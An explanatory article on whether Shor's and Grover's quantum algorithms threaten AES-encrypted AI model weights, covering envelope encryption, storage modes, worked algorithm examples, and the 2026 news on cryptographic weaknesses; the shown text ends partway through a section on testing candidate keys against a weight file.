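# Grover's algorithm and the security of encrypted AI model weights

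## How stored model weights are encrypted

Grover's algorithm, published by Lov Grover in 1996, is a search method for quantum computers. It finds one marked item among N possibilities in roughly √N steps, while an ordinary computer needs on the order of N. An encryption key is one item among a very large number of possible keys, so the algorithm matters to anyone who relies on thieves being unable to guess a key. That includes AI developers, who keep their models' weights in encrypted files, usually with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). More than one kind of cryptography protects these files, and how well they would resist a quantum computer depends a good deal on which kind a thief has to break at each point.

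Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They make up the model together with its architecture, which describes how its layers fit together. RAND (2024), the US policy research organisation, put the weights of the largest models at terabytes. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. Training is the expensive part, and RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that cost and needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a competitor could then retrain the stolen model for its own purposes or sell access to it at almost no extra cost.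 The original developer's usage limits and monitoring would no longer apply.

The official guidance document *Deploying AI Systems Securely* therefore recommends encrypting weights at rest (in storage) and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally without releasing them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also recommends encrypting weights in transit (as they move across a network).

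### Symmetric encryption and AES

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. *A Survey on the Quantum Security of Block Cipher-Based Cryptography* (Bootsma and De Vries, 2024) defines a symmetric encryption scheme as three algorithms. The first generates a key, the second uses the key to turn a message into unreadable ciphertext, and the third uses the key to turn the ciphertext back into the message or reports an error.

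AES is the standard cipher of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it in an open competition, and NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies it. AES is a block cipher. Every version encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits (16 bytes), using a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The numbers in the names AES-128 and AES-256 refer to the length of the key.

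The cipher arranges the 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid and puts the grid through a number of rounds: 10 for AES-128, 12 for AES-192 and 14 for AES-256. A round has four steps:

- substitute every byte for another according to a fixed table;
- shift the last three rows of the grid sideways, each by a different distance;
- mix the four bytes within each column by multiplying them with a fixed matrix;
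- combine the grid with a round key, bit by bit, using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that flips a bit wherever the key has a 1.

The last round leaves out the column mixing, and an extra XOR with a round key comes before the first round. A separate routine expands the original key into all the round keys. Only the XOR steps use the key. The other steps are public and anyone can reverse them, so the secrecy of the data depends on the secrecy of the key.

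### GCM for files, XTS for disks

A file is much longer than the cipher's 16-byte block, and encrypting each block separately in the same way would turn identical blocks into identical ciphertext. A mode of operation is a method for applying the cipher to long data. Two modes are common in storage.

Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which NIST (2007) standardised, is the common choice for files. AES encrypts a running counter, and the software XORs the output with the data. The counter starts from a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. As CryptoSys' *AES-GCM authenticated encryption* describes, GCM returns a ciphertext exactly as long as the original and a short authentication tag. On decryption the software recomputes the tag, and a mismatch means that someone has altered the file or that the key is wrong.

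The tag also helps protect the weights against theft. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes an attacker who cannot read an encrypted model but can flip bits in it, let the victim's device load the result, and watch how the model's outputs change. By repeating this enough times, the attacker might obtain a copy of the weights. A device that checks the tag refuses to load the altered file.

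XTS is the mode for whole disks. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, list the disk-encryption programs BitLocker, VeraCrypt and Cryptsetup among its users. A disk reads and writes in fixed sectors, typically of 4,096 bytes, and has no spare room for tags, so XTS has to produce ciphertext of the same size and nothing more. For a block P it computes

C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,

where E_K is AES under the key K and ⊕ is XOR. The mask T comes from encrypting the sector's number under a second key, K_T, and adjusting the result for the block's position in the sector. Identical data in different places therefore looks different. But there is no check on tampering, and the simplest threat that XTS addresses is a stolen drive.

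XTS key lengths can be misleading because XTS uses two AES keys and the advertised length counts both. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010) gives a key size of 256 bits for XTS-AES-128 and 512 bits for XTS-AES-256. A disk with a "256-bit XTS key" therefore uses AES-128 and should be grouped with AES-128 when assessing key search attacks. VeraCrypt's *Modes of Operation* specifies two 256-bit keys, which corresponds to the stronger XTS-AES-256.

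NIST is revising its documents on both GCM and XTS. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* proposes a wider form of GCM for a cipher with 256-bit blocks. The draft in NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) clarifies, among other things, how much data one XTS key pair may cover. The limits that Brož and Sedláček discussed in an earlier industry draft work out to between 1 and 256 tebibytes, and a store of large models could hold that much data.

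### Public keys, hashes and bits of security

Symmetric encryption requires both parties to have the same key, so they need a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography provides one. Each party has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner or check the owner's signature, but decrypting and signing require the private key. Two computers with no prior contact can also use public-key methods to agree on a new symmetric key over an open connection. The common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would solve those problems efficiently.

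A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length fingerprint without using a key. SHA-256, for example, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different fingerprint. Software uses hashes to check that a download is intact, to prepare a file for signing, and to derive one key from another.

Cryptographers compare all these methods in bits of security. A method has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. For a sound symmetric cipher with a random key, that attack is not much faster than trying every key, so AES-128 has about 128 bits of security. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try all 2^128 (roughly 3.4 × 10^38) keys.

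A key can be weaker than its length suggests, though. A 3,072-bit RSA key has only about 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, because factoring is much faster than guessing. Keys made from passwords can be even weaker. Suppose a program turns a password of eight random lower-case letters into a 256-bit AES key. A thief only has to try the 26^8 possible passwords, or about 2^38. Deliberately slowing the conversion helps somewhat. If each guess takes a million steps, that adds 20 bits, for a total of about 58. Estimates of what a quantum computer could do to AES assume a randomly chosen key. Ordinary hardware would break this password-based key long before a quantum computer did, even though the file is labelled AES-256.

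### One weight file, from storage to server

Frontier developers disclose little about how they handle their keys, but published tools follow much the same pattern, known as envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* and Alibaba Cloud's *use envelope encryption* both describe this arrangement. The AWS client stores the encrypted data key with the encrypted object.

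A developer with a two-terabyte weight file might use a key-management service, a server that holds the wrapping key and does not release it. This server often contains a hardware security module.

| Step | What happens | Kind of cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's software draws a random 256-bit data key | Symmetric key |
| 2 | The software encrypts the weight file under the data key with AES-256-GCM | Symmetric |
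| 3 | The software opens a secure connection to the key-management service and sends it the data key | Public-key to set up the connection, symmetric afterwards |
| 4 | The service encrypts ("wraps") the data key under the wrapping key and returns the result | Symmetric, or public-key if the wrapping key is an RSA key |
| 5 | The software stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file and erases the plain data key | None |
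| 6 | The developer signs the file's header | Public-key |
| 7 | Later, a server that is to run the model checks the signature and opens its own connection to the service | Public-key to check and to connect, symmetric afterwards |
| 8 | The service unwraps the data key and sends it over that connection | Same kind as step 4 for the unwrapping, symmetric for the sending |
| 9 | The server decrypts the weights into memory | Symmetric |

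GCM accepts at most about 64 gibibytes in one call, so software has to encrypt a file of this size in pieces. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a file format that encrypts each tensor, one of the large tables of numbers that make up a model, with its own random data key. A master key wraps the data keys, and the wrapped keys go into the file's header along with their nonces and tags. The header stays readable so that software can find and load single tensors, and a digital signature protects it from alteration. Suitable algorithms include AES-GCM with 256-bit keys for the encryption and Ed25519, an elliptic-curve method, for the signature. The developer can put the file on a public download site, provided that only authorised users receive the master key.

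Step 4 deserves the closest look in any actual deployment, because two stores both described as "AES-256" may differ in whether they encrypt the data key with symmetric or public-key methods. Amazon's key-management service can do this step with symmetric methods alone. According to AWS, it uses SHA-256 to derive a fresh 256-bit key for every encryption call, then uses that key with AES-GCM. But AWS also supports RSA wrapping keys in some versions of its storage software. AWS's *About data encryption* lists the ability to combine symmetric encryption for the data with public-key encryption for the data key as an advantage of envelope encryption.

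Envelope encryption makes a wrapping key easy to replace, because the service re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key and leaves the two terabytes of weights unchanged. But replacing the key doesn't protect copies already stolen. A thief who took the file and the wrapped data key before the replacement can still open both with the old wrapping key.

If step 4 uses symmetric encryption, a thief who copies everything in the storage system gets an AES-encrypted file, an AES-encrypted data key and a signature, which does not encrypt anything. To read the weights, the thief must find a 256-bit key, either the data key or the key that wraps it. Someone who recorded the network traffic of steps 3 and 7–8, or who finds an RSA-wrapped key beside the file, can attack the public-key cryptography instead.

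### The limit of encryption at rest

The protection ends at step 9. A model cannot run on ordinary AES ciphertext, so the server holds the weights in readable form for as long as it answers requests. An intruder who can read the server's memory during that time does not need the key. *CloakLM* notes that the same weights stay in service unchanged across millions of requests, on rented chips and in shared data centres.

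Confidential computing is a set of hardware features the industry uses for "protecting data while it is in use" (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The processor keeps the working memory encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), these systems typically also include attestation, in which the hardware proves what code it is running. A key-management service can require that proof before it releases a data key in step 8.

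### Quantum terms

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has a state of the form a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the amplitudes a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in superposition. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and ends the superposition.

A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so 128 qubits can hold every possible AES-128 key in superposition. Measuring them returns only one key, which is random if all the amplitudes are equal. A quantum algorithm therefore has to raise the amplitude of the right answer before the measurement. It does this with quantum gates, which are reversible operations that each act on one or a few qubits.

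Physical qubits are fragile, and their gates introduce too many errors for a computation as long as a key search. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, so that errors can be detected and corrected during the computation.

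## The claim that quantum computers break all encryption

Popular accounts often treat encryption as one thing that a quantum computer will eventually break. According to the full headline of Space Daily's *Almost every encrypted secret being protected today* (2026), these secrets should become readable within a decade. The summary above *The quantum algorithm that could crack the world* (Ball, 2026) describes an algorithm that "could undermine almost all digital security". According to the summary above *Is post-quantum cryptography still 'unhackable'?* (Thompson, 2026), "current cryptographic systems will become obsolete" once quantum computers are common.

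Official sources can be just as broad. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for the government's classified networks, wrote in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* in October 2026 that a powerful enough quantum computer could break through "traditional encryption" exponentially faster. The sentence does not distinguish public-key methods from symmetric ciphers such as AES, so a developer storing AES-encrypted weights could easily conclude that quantum computers will eventually break that encryption.

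### The argument behind the claim

A serious argument for this view concerns how machines agree on AES keys, and it doesn't require any weakness in AES itself. Suppose a server connects to a key-management service to fetch a data key. To set up a shared AES key for the connection, the two machines send each other their public keys. Each then computes the same AES key by combining its own private key with the public key it received. An eavesdropper sees only the public keys.

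With a large quantum computer, the eavesdropper could run Shor's algorithm on one of those public keys to get the matching private key. The eavesdropper could then repeat the server's calculation to get the AES key and decrypt the recording. The attack would work equally well whether the AES key has 128 bits or 256.

Almost every secure connection on the internet starts with an exchange of this kind, which is why the claim is so sweeping. Federal News Network's *defending against the cryptographic risk posed by quantum computing* (2020) warned that any system using the public-key standards of the time would be vulnerable, from home appliances to national security systems. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes the NSA calling public-key cryptography a "critical component" in protecting national security information. The argument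 is that if public-key cryptography fails, whatever depends on it fails too.

### The headlines of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and it seemed that encryption had already been broken without a quantum computer. Tangermann (2026) reported the news under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, but acknowledged in the article that no AI company had publicly announced a break of RSA. Simons (2026), in *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems*, asked whether AI had cracked the encryption used by banks, infrastructure "and everything else".

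The official wording was much narrower. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quoted the agencies as referring to "some cryptographic systems" and saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". It also noted that the NSA's guidance did not call any of the listed algorithms broken. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that confirmed weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" without naming an algorithm. MacDonald's (2026) headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*, was closer to that wording.

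A day later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Constantin (2026) put that possibility in the headline, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*. These reports use the word "encryption" too vaguely for an owner of AES-encrypted files to learn much from them.

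The NSA's list of methods for operators to look for is the best public clue to what the discoveries affect. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) reviewed the list in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, and every method the NSA singled out is a public-key method. He inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a big advance in quantum hardware. Even the most alarming comment that Tangermann quoted, from the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was a warning to treat RSA and elliptic curves as compromised. The December news therefore adds to the worry about public-key cryptography, but it isn't evidence that anyone can break AES, with or without a quantum computer.

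### Shor's algorithm as a search for a period

An RSA public key includes a large number n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor n can compute the private key. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* describes a method in which a quantum computer finds the length of a repeating pattern, and an ordinary computer uses that length to calculate the primes.

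The pattern comes from taking successive powers of a number x that shares no factor with n, and keeping only the remainder of each after division by n (written "mod n"). The remainders eventually come back to 1 and the sequence repeats. The number of steps in one cycle is the period, r.

With n = 21 and x = 2, the sequence is:

| Exponent a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
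| 2^a mod 21 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The period is 6, so 2^6 − 1 must be a multiple of 21, and it is: 63 = 3 × 21. Because 6 is even, this number also splits into two brackets:

2^6 − 1 = (2^3 − 1)(2^3 + 1) = 7 × 9.

Neither 7 nor 9 is a multiple of 21, but their product is, so each must share a factor with 21. The greatest common divisor of 7 and 21 is 7, and that of 9 and 21 is 3, which gives the two prime factors of 21. Ordinary computers find greatest common divisors very quickly, even for numbers with thousands of digits.

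Some choices of x fail. The powers of 4 have period 3, which is odd, so it can't be halved evenly. The powers of 5 have period 6, but 5^3 + 1 = 126 is a multiple of 21, so the brackets don't give the factors. Of the 12 numbers below 21 that share no factor with it, 6 give the primes. For an RSA key the chance of success is also at least one half, so a few attempts are normally enough.

Finding the period is the hard part. For a 2,048-bit n it can be hundreds of digits long, and nobody could list the powers until they repeat. For n = 21, the quantum computer would find it like this:

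1. The machine puts nine qubits into an equal superposition of all exponents from 0 to 511. (The range has to exceed n², here 441.)
2. It computes 2^a mod 21 for the whole superposition and holds the results in a second group of qubits. Exponents with the same result are now 6 apart. For example, the result 8 goes with 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on.
3. It applies a quantum Fourier transform to the exponents. This operation makes most of the amplitudes cancel, while those close to multiples of 512/6 (about 85.3) add up.
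4. It measures the first group of qubits. The reading is usually 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 or 427.
5. An ordinary computer divides the reading by 512 and finds the closest fraction with a denominator below 21. A reading of 427 gives about 0.834, which is closest to 5/6, so the period is 6.

A single run can fail to find the period. A reading of 171, for example, gives 1/3, which suggests a period of 3. But 2^3 leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 1, so the operator runs the machine again.

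Without the Fourier transform in step 3, the measurement would return one random exponent and its result, which an ordinary computer could easily calculate. The transform helps only because the results repeat at a regular interval.

### Why longer RSA keys are little help

Computing the powers of x takes most of the time in Shor's algorithm. The computation is manageable because a computer can reach a huge exponent by squaring repeatedly to get x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on. For a 2,048-bit n, the exponents are about 4,096 bits long, so the machine needs a few thousand squarings and multiplications, even though the superposition contains about 2^4096 exponents.

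With longhand multiplication, each of those operations takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the key length. The total therefore grows with the cube of the key length, and doubling the length makes the attack about eight times as long. Faster multiplication brings the growth down to

O((log n)² (log log n)(log log log n)),

where log n is proportional to the key length. The lecture paper *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm* gives the same figure. Both rates are polynomial, meaning that a fixed power of the key length limits the number of steps.

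The number field sieve, the best factoring method for ordinary computers that Shor cited, takes about exp(c(log n)^(1/3)(log log n)^(2/3)) steps to factor a number n. With the usual value of c, about 1.92, going from a 2,048-bit key to a 4,096-bit key makes the sieve roughly a trillion times slower. The longer key slows the quantum attack by a factor of eight at most, apart from the overheads of a larger machine, and slows the key's legitimate owner by a similar factor. Shor speculated that, for very long keys, faster quantum multiplication could make breaking RSA faster than encrypting with it.

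Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve keys by finding a period. Points on the curve can be added together, and a public key Q is a fixed point P added to itself d times, where d is the private key. An attacker can compute aP + bQ for any whole numbers a and b. Since Q = dP, increasing a by d and reducing b by 1 gives the same point. The results therefore repeat in a pattern set by d, and a two-variable version of the algorithm uses that pattern to recover d.

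### Why the method does not carry over to AES

RSA and elliptic curve cryptography depend on this regularity. The owner of an RSA key can decrypt because powers mod n follow exact rules, and the period comes from those same rules. In the example above, adding 1 to the exponent always doubles the result mod 21.

AES has no comparable rule connecting one key's output to the next. Encrypting a block of 128 zero bits with AES-128 under an all-zero key produces a ciphertext that begins 66e94bd4 in hexadecimal. Changing only the first bit of the key to 1 produces one that begins 0edd33d3. The two ciphertexts differ in 65 of their 128 bits, about as many as if the second had been drawn at random.

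Much of this comes from the substitution table, which AES uses both in its rounds and in expanding the key. Without the table, the cipher would be a set of linear equations that a laptop could solve for the key, given one block of plaintext and its ciphertext. With the table, cryptographers have found no shortcut that works on the full cipher and is much faster than trying keys.

To use Shor's approach against AES, an attacker would need a function that a quantum computer can evaluate and whose period reveals the key. It wouldn't be enough for a few keys to produce the same ciphertext, since that would only reduce the number of keys to try. Nobody has published a suitable function for the full cipher under ordinary conditions of attack. (An older method for finding hidden periods, Simon's algorithm, does break some other symmetric designs if the attacker has unusual access to the victim's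 device.)

That leaves a general search, in which the attacker can test whether a candidate key is right but learns nothing from a wrong key about where to look next. Grover's algorithm makes quantum computers faster at this too, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the key length.

Cryptographers have studied AES since the public competition of the late 1990s without finding a usable period, but nobody has proved that none exists. The history of factoring suggests that this record is limited evidence. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) says factoring has been studied for about 350 years, and adds that RSA only "probably" depends on it. Those centuries of work with ordinary mathematics gave no warning of Shor's quantum method, which appeared in 1994, less than a decade after the physicist David Deutsch first asked explicitly whether quantum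 mechanics could speed up computation.

The December disclosures are another reason for some caution. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses they found had always been in the mathematics, and something similar could turn up in AES. Still, the algorithm for breaking RSA with a quantum computer already exists, and attackers lack only a machine that can run it. A comparable break of AES would also require a new discovery.

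### The key exchange and the cipher

The popular claim is right about the public-key step. If two machines agree on an AES key using RSA or elliptic curves, a large quantum computer could recover that key from a recording of the exchange, and a longer AES key wouldn't help. It is wrong to extend this claim to the cipher itself. An NSA announcement reproduced in The Quantum Insider's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* (2022) described the threat as one to "public-key systems", which is more precise than the wording on the agency's 2026 web page.

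If a developer encrypts a weight file with AES-256 and then sends it over an ordinary secure connection, an eavesdropper who records the transfer and later breaks the connection's key exchange gets a file that is still encrypted under its own data key. Shor's algorithm can recover that data key only if a public-key step exposes it, for example if the key was sent over a recorded connection or encrypted with an RSA key.

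## The claim that quantum computers halve the strength of a key

Many security writers accept that Shor's algorithm doesn't work on AES, but warn that Grover's algorithm halves the strength of every symmetric key. *Quantum Computing for Cybersecurity Professionals* gives the usual textbook version, that AES-128 offers 64 bits of security against a quantum computer and AES-256 offers 128. The standard advice is therefore to double the key length.

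Grover's algorithm halves a key's strength in bits, which reduces the attacker's work by much more than half. Halving the work would reduce the key's strength by only one bit. Going from 128 bits to 64 divides the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. A million ordinary processors, each testing a billion keys a second, could try every 64-bit key in about five hours.

If the halving rule is right, a developer who encrypts weights with AES-256 doesn't need to change anything, because 128 bits of strength is still far too much to break. Weights encrypted with AES-128 would be at risk, and so would a disk encrypted with a "256-bit XTS key", which uses AES-128.

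### What NIST said in 2016 and since

The best-known official source for the rule is NIST's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016). It includes a table of what a large quantum computer would do to common algorithms. The table lists RSA and elliptic curves as "No longer secure" and AES as "Larger key sizes needed".

The table leaves out qualifications that appear in the text around it. Chen and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether Grover's algorithm would ever matter in practice, but that doubling the key size would be enough if it did. Later in the report they called doubling a "simple heuristic" and noted that experts had not agreed on safe key lengths. They thought the rule might be too cautious, because quantum hardware would probably cost more than ordinary hardware, or not cautious enough, because it did not account for more sophisticated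 quantum attacks.

The NSA also asked for longer keys. Cook (2019) summarised its interim advice as keeping established methods but lengthening the keys, which for AES meant going from 128 bits to 256. The agency's current rules for national security systems still require AES-256, but this doesn't show whether it accepts the halving rule. Valsorda points out in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that the NSA's older rules already required a 256-bit level for Top Secret material, and he thinks it now applies one oversized level to everything for simplicity. He adds that if the NSA believed in halving, it would need a 512-bit version of AES to keep that level, and no such version exists. But the NSA might believe in halving and consider the remaining 128 bits enough.

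NIST has since moved away from the rule. In November 2018 it added an answer to its FAQ on whether users should double the length of their AES keys now. It wrote that Grover's algorithm would quite likely give "little or no advantage in attacking AES", and that AES-128 would remain secure for decades unless someone found a new weakness in the cipher. Users could keep using all three key lengths. The draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) states that NIST did not expect to have to replace its symmetric standards. Slides by Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, list symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers as still approved.

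In its 2018 answer, NIST accepted the mathematics behind the rule, which is that a quantum computer needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps. But NIST came to doubt whether those steps are comparable to the steps of an ordinary search, which depends on what a step of Grover's algorithm involves.

### How the search works

*A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) uses the example of a phone directory with N names in random order. Finding one name means reading entries until it turns up, which takes about N/2 entries on average. Guessing a sound cipher's key is the same kind of problem, with keys in place of names.

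To search for a key of n bits, of which there are N = 2^n, a quantum computer would go through these steps:

1. It puts n qubits into an equal superposition, so that every possible key has the amplitude 1/√N.
2. It applies the oracle, a circuit that tests each candidate key. The oracle flips the sign of the right key's amplitude and leaves the others alone.
3. It reflects all the amplitudes about their mean. If the mean is m, an amplitude a becomes 2m − a, so whatever was below the mean ends up the same distance above it.
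4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds fixed in advance, then measures the qubits and reads off a key.

Building the oracle doesn't require knowing the key, because the circuit only has to check whether a candidate key is correct.

A measurement could not detect the sign flip alone, since −1/√N has the same square as 1/√N. But the flip puts the right key's amplitude well below the mean, so the reflection sends it well above. When N is large, the mean stays very close to 1/√N, and the reflection in the first round takes the right key's amplitude from −1/√N to about 3/√N. Each of the next rounds adds about 2/√N more.

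The square root in Grover's result comes from this steady growth in amplitude. Each key an ordinary search tries adds 1/N to its *probability* of success, so it needs about N tries. Each round of the quantum search adds about 2/√N to the correct key's *amplitude*, which has to grow only to 1, so the search needs on the order of √N rounds. Grover proved that the gain per round stays above 1/(2√N) until the chance of success reaches one half.

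### A search among eight keys

A three-bit key has eight possible values, so a reader can follow the whole calculation by hand. Each value's amplitude starts at 1/√8, or about 0.354. Measuring amplitudes in multiples of 1/√8 makes the arithmetic easier, because each one then starts at 1.

In the first round, the oracle changes the right key from 1 to −1. The other seven stay at 1, so the mean is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. The reflection takes the right key to 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 and each wrong key to 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The chance of measuring the right key is now 2.5²/8, or about 78%. Further rounds work in the same way:

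| Rounds completed | Right key | Each wrong key | Chance of measuring the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 2.75 | −0.25 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 1.625 | −0.875 | 33.0% |
| 4 | −0.3125 | −1.0625 | 1.2% |

After two rounds the machine would almost certainly return the right key. An ordinary computer that tested two keys would find it only a quarter of the time.

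The third round undoes much of this progress. By then the wrong keys have slightly negative amplitudes, so all eight amplitudes are negative once the oracle flips the right key's to −2.75. Their mean is −0.5625, and reflecting about it lowers the right key's amplitude to 1.625 and moves the wrong keys' amplitudes further from zero. After a fourth round, the machine would be less likely to find the right key than a random guess.

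### The formula for success

The rise and fall in the table follows a simple formula. All the wrong keys start with the same amplitude and go through the same operations, so they stay equal to one another. Two numbers therefore describe the state of the search: s, the amplitude of the right key, and c, which is √(N − 1) times the amplitude of a single wrong key. The probabilities of all the keys add up to 1, so

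s² + c² = 1.

The point (c, s) therefore lies on a circle of radius 1, and a single angle φ fixes its position, with s = sin φ and c = cos φ. At the start s = 1/√N, so the search begins at the small angle θ for which

sin θ = 1/√N.

The oracle changes s to −s, which turns φ into −φ. Geometrically, it reflects the point in the horizontal axis.

Step 3 is also a reflection, across the line at angle θ where the search began. It leaves the starting state unchanged, because the amplitudes there are all equal and so each one equals the mean. It reverses any state at right angles to the starting state, because the amplitudes of such a state average zero and each a becomes −a. Step 3 therefore turns any angle φ into 2θ − φ.

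Putting the two together, one round takes φ to −φ and then to 2θ + φ. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Palindromic Structure of Depth-Efficient Quantum Search Algorithms*, describe the same fact in general terms: two reflections in a row make a rotation. Every round turns the state by the same angle, 2θ. After k rounds the angle is (2k + 1)θ, and the chance of measuring the right key is

P = sin²((2k + 1)θ).

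For eight keys, θ is about 20.7°. The angle starts at 20.7° and rises to 62.1°, 103.5° and then 144.9°, and the squares of their sines are the first four percentages in the table. Two rounds is the best stopping point because 103.5° is the closest the search gets to 90°.

With four keys, θ is 30° and one round brings the angle to exactly 90°, so the search cannot fail. Burke and Mc Goldrick (2025) point out in *Deterministic Quantum Search via Recursive Oracle Expansion* that this is the only case, apart from trivial ones, in which Grover's original method is certain to work.

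In general the best number of rounds is the one that makes (2k + 1)θ as close as possible to a right angle, or π/2 in radians. Solving for k gives π/(4θ) − 1/2. For a large N, θ is almost equal to 1/√N, so the number of rounds is about

k ≈ (π/4)√N.

Boyer, Brassard and colleagues derived these formulas in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (1996), the same year as Grover's paper. They also showed that a search stopped at the right round fails with probability at most 1/N, which is negligible for a 128-bit key.

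The advice to double the key length follows from the same formula. The square root of 2^n is 2^(n/2), so the number of quantum search rounds doubles only with every two bits added to the key, and a key needs 256 bits to make a quantum computer run about 2^128 rounds.

A better quantum search could not lower that number much further if the attacker knows nothing about the structure of the problem. Grover cited a proof that any quantum search under that condition needs on the order of √N tests. Boyer and colleagues tightened the limit, showing that no method could reach an even chance of success with much less than half as many tests as Grover's. These results strongly support the halving rule, because they mean that someone who doubles the length of a key is safe against every quantum attack that works only by testing keys, including methods nobody has invented yet. They do not cover attacks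 that exploit some weakness inside AES.

### Stopping at the right round

The operator of a quantum search cannot check its progress, because a measurement ends the superposition and the search. The operator therefore has to calculate the number of rounds from the formula beforehand. Burke and Mc Goldrick call running too many rounds "overcooking".

Grover proved that some number of rounds below √(2N) gives at least an even chance of success. Boyer and colleagues warned that knowing such a number exists is not enough to run the algorithm safely, because the chance has dropped below 9.5% by round √(2N). The chance is about 50% after half the ideal number of rounds and almost zero after twice the ideal number.

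An operator can save time by stopping a little early and starting again after a failure, which an ordinary computer can detect at once by trying to decrypt the file with the measured key. In a search among 2^20 possibilities, about a million, 804 rounds make success almost certain. Stopping after 596 rounds succeeds 84% of the time, and the average total, including repeats, is about 706 rounds. This cuts the expected work by about 12% for any large N, but lowers the strength of a key by less than a fifth of a bit.

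A more serious problem arises when several keys pass the oracle's test. With t right answers, the angle grows faster, and the ideal number of rounds falls to about (π/4)√(N/t). An operator who believes there is only one answer will run too many rounds. In the million-item search, if four items match, 804 rounds have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding one of them.

Boyer and colleagues showed how to avoid this problem when t is unknown. The machine runs a random number of rounds, chosen from a range that starts small and widens after each failure, and it still finishes in on the order of √(N/t) rounds on average. An attacker looking for an encryption key can more simply make the test strict enough that only one key can pass.

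### Testing keys against a weight file

Suppose a thief has copied a weight file encrypted with AES-256-GCM, but has no recording of any key exchange and no RSA-wrapped key to attack. To run Grover's algorithm, the thief needs a test that distinguishes the right key from wrong ones. The simplest test uses known plaintext, a part of the file whose original content the thief knows or can guess.

Weight files often contain a part that a thief can predict. Files in the widely used safetensors format, for example, begin with a header that lists the name, number type and shape of every tensor in readable text. Encrypting the whole file encrypts the header too, but anyone who knows the model's architecture can predict much of what it says, and a thief needs only a few dozen bytes of it to check whether a guessed key is correct.

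Because GCM XORs the data with AES's output, XORing the guessed header with the stolen ciphertext gives back that output. The thief also knows the counter values that went into AES, because they follow a fixed pattern from the nonce, which sits unencrypted beside the file. Each 16-byte block of known header thus supplies a pair (x, y) with

AES_K(x) = y

for the unknown key K. The oracle has to check which candidate keys satisfy this equation.

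A single pair isn't enough. AES turns a given block into one of 2^128 possible outputs, and a wrong key produces the expected one by chance with a probability of 1 in 2^128. For a 128-bit key there are nearly 2^128 wrong keys, so on average one of them will match by accident. For a 256-bit key there are far more:

| Blocks compared | Wrong keys expected to match, AES-128 | Wrong keys expected to match, AES-256 |
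|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 2^128 |
| 2 | about 2^−128 | about 1 |
| 3 | about 2^−256 | about 2^−128 |

Two blocks are therefore enough to single out an AES-128 key, and three blocks, or 48 bytes, to single out an AES-256 key.

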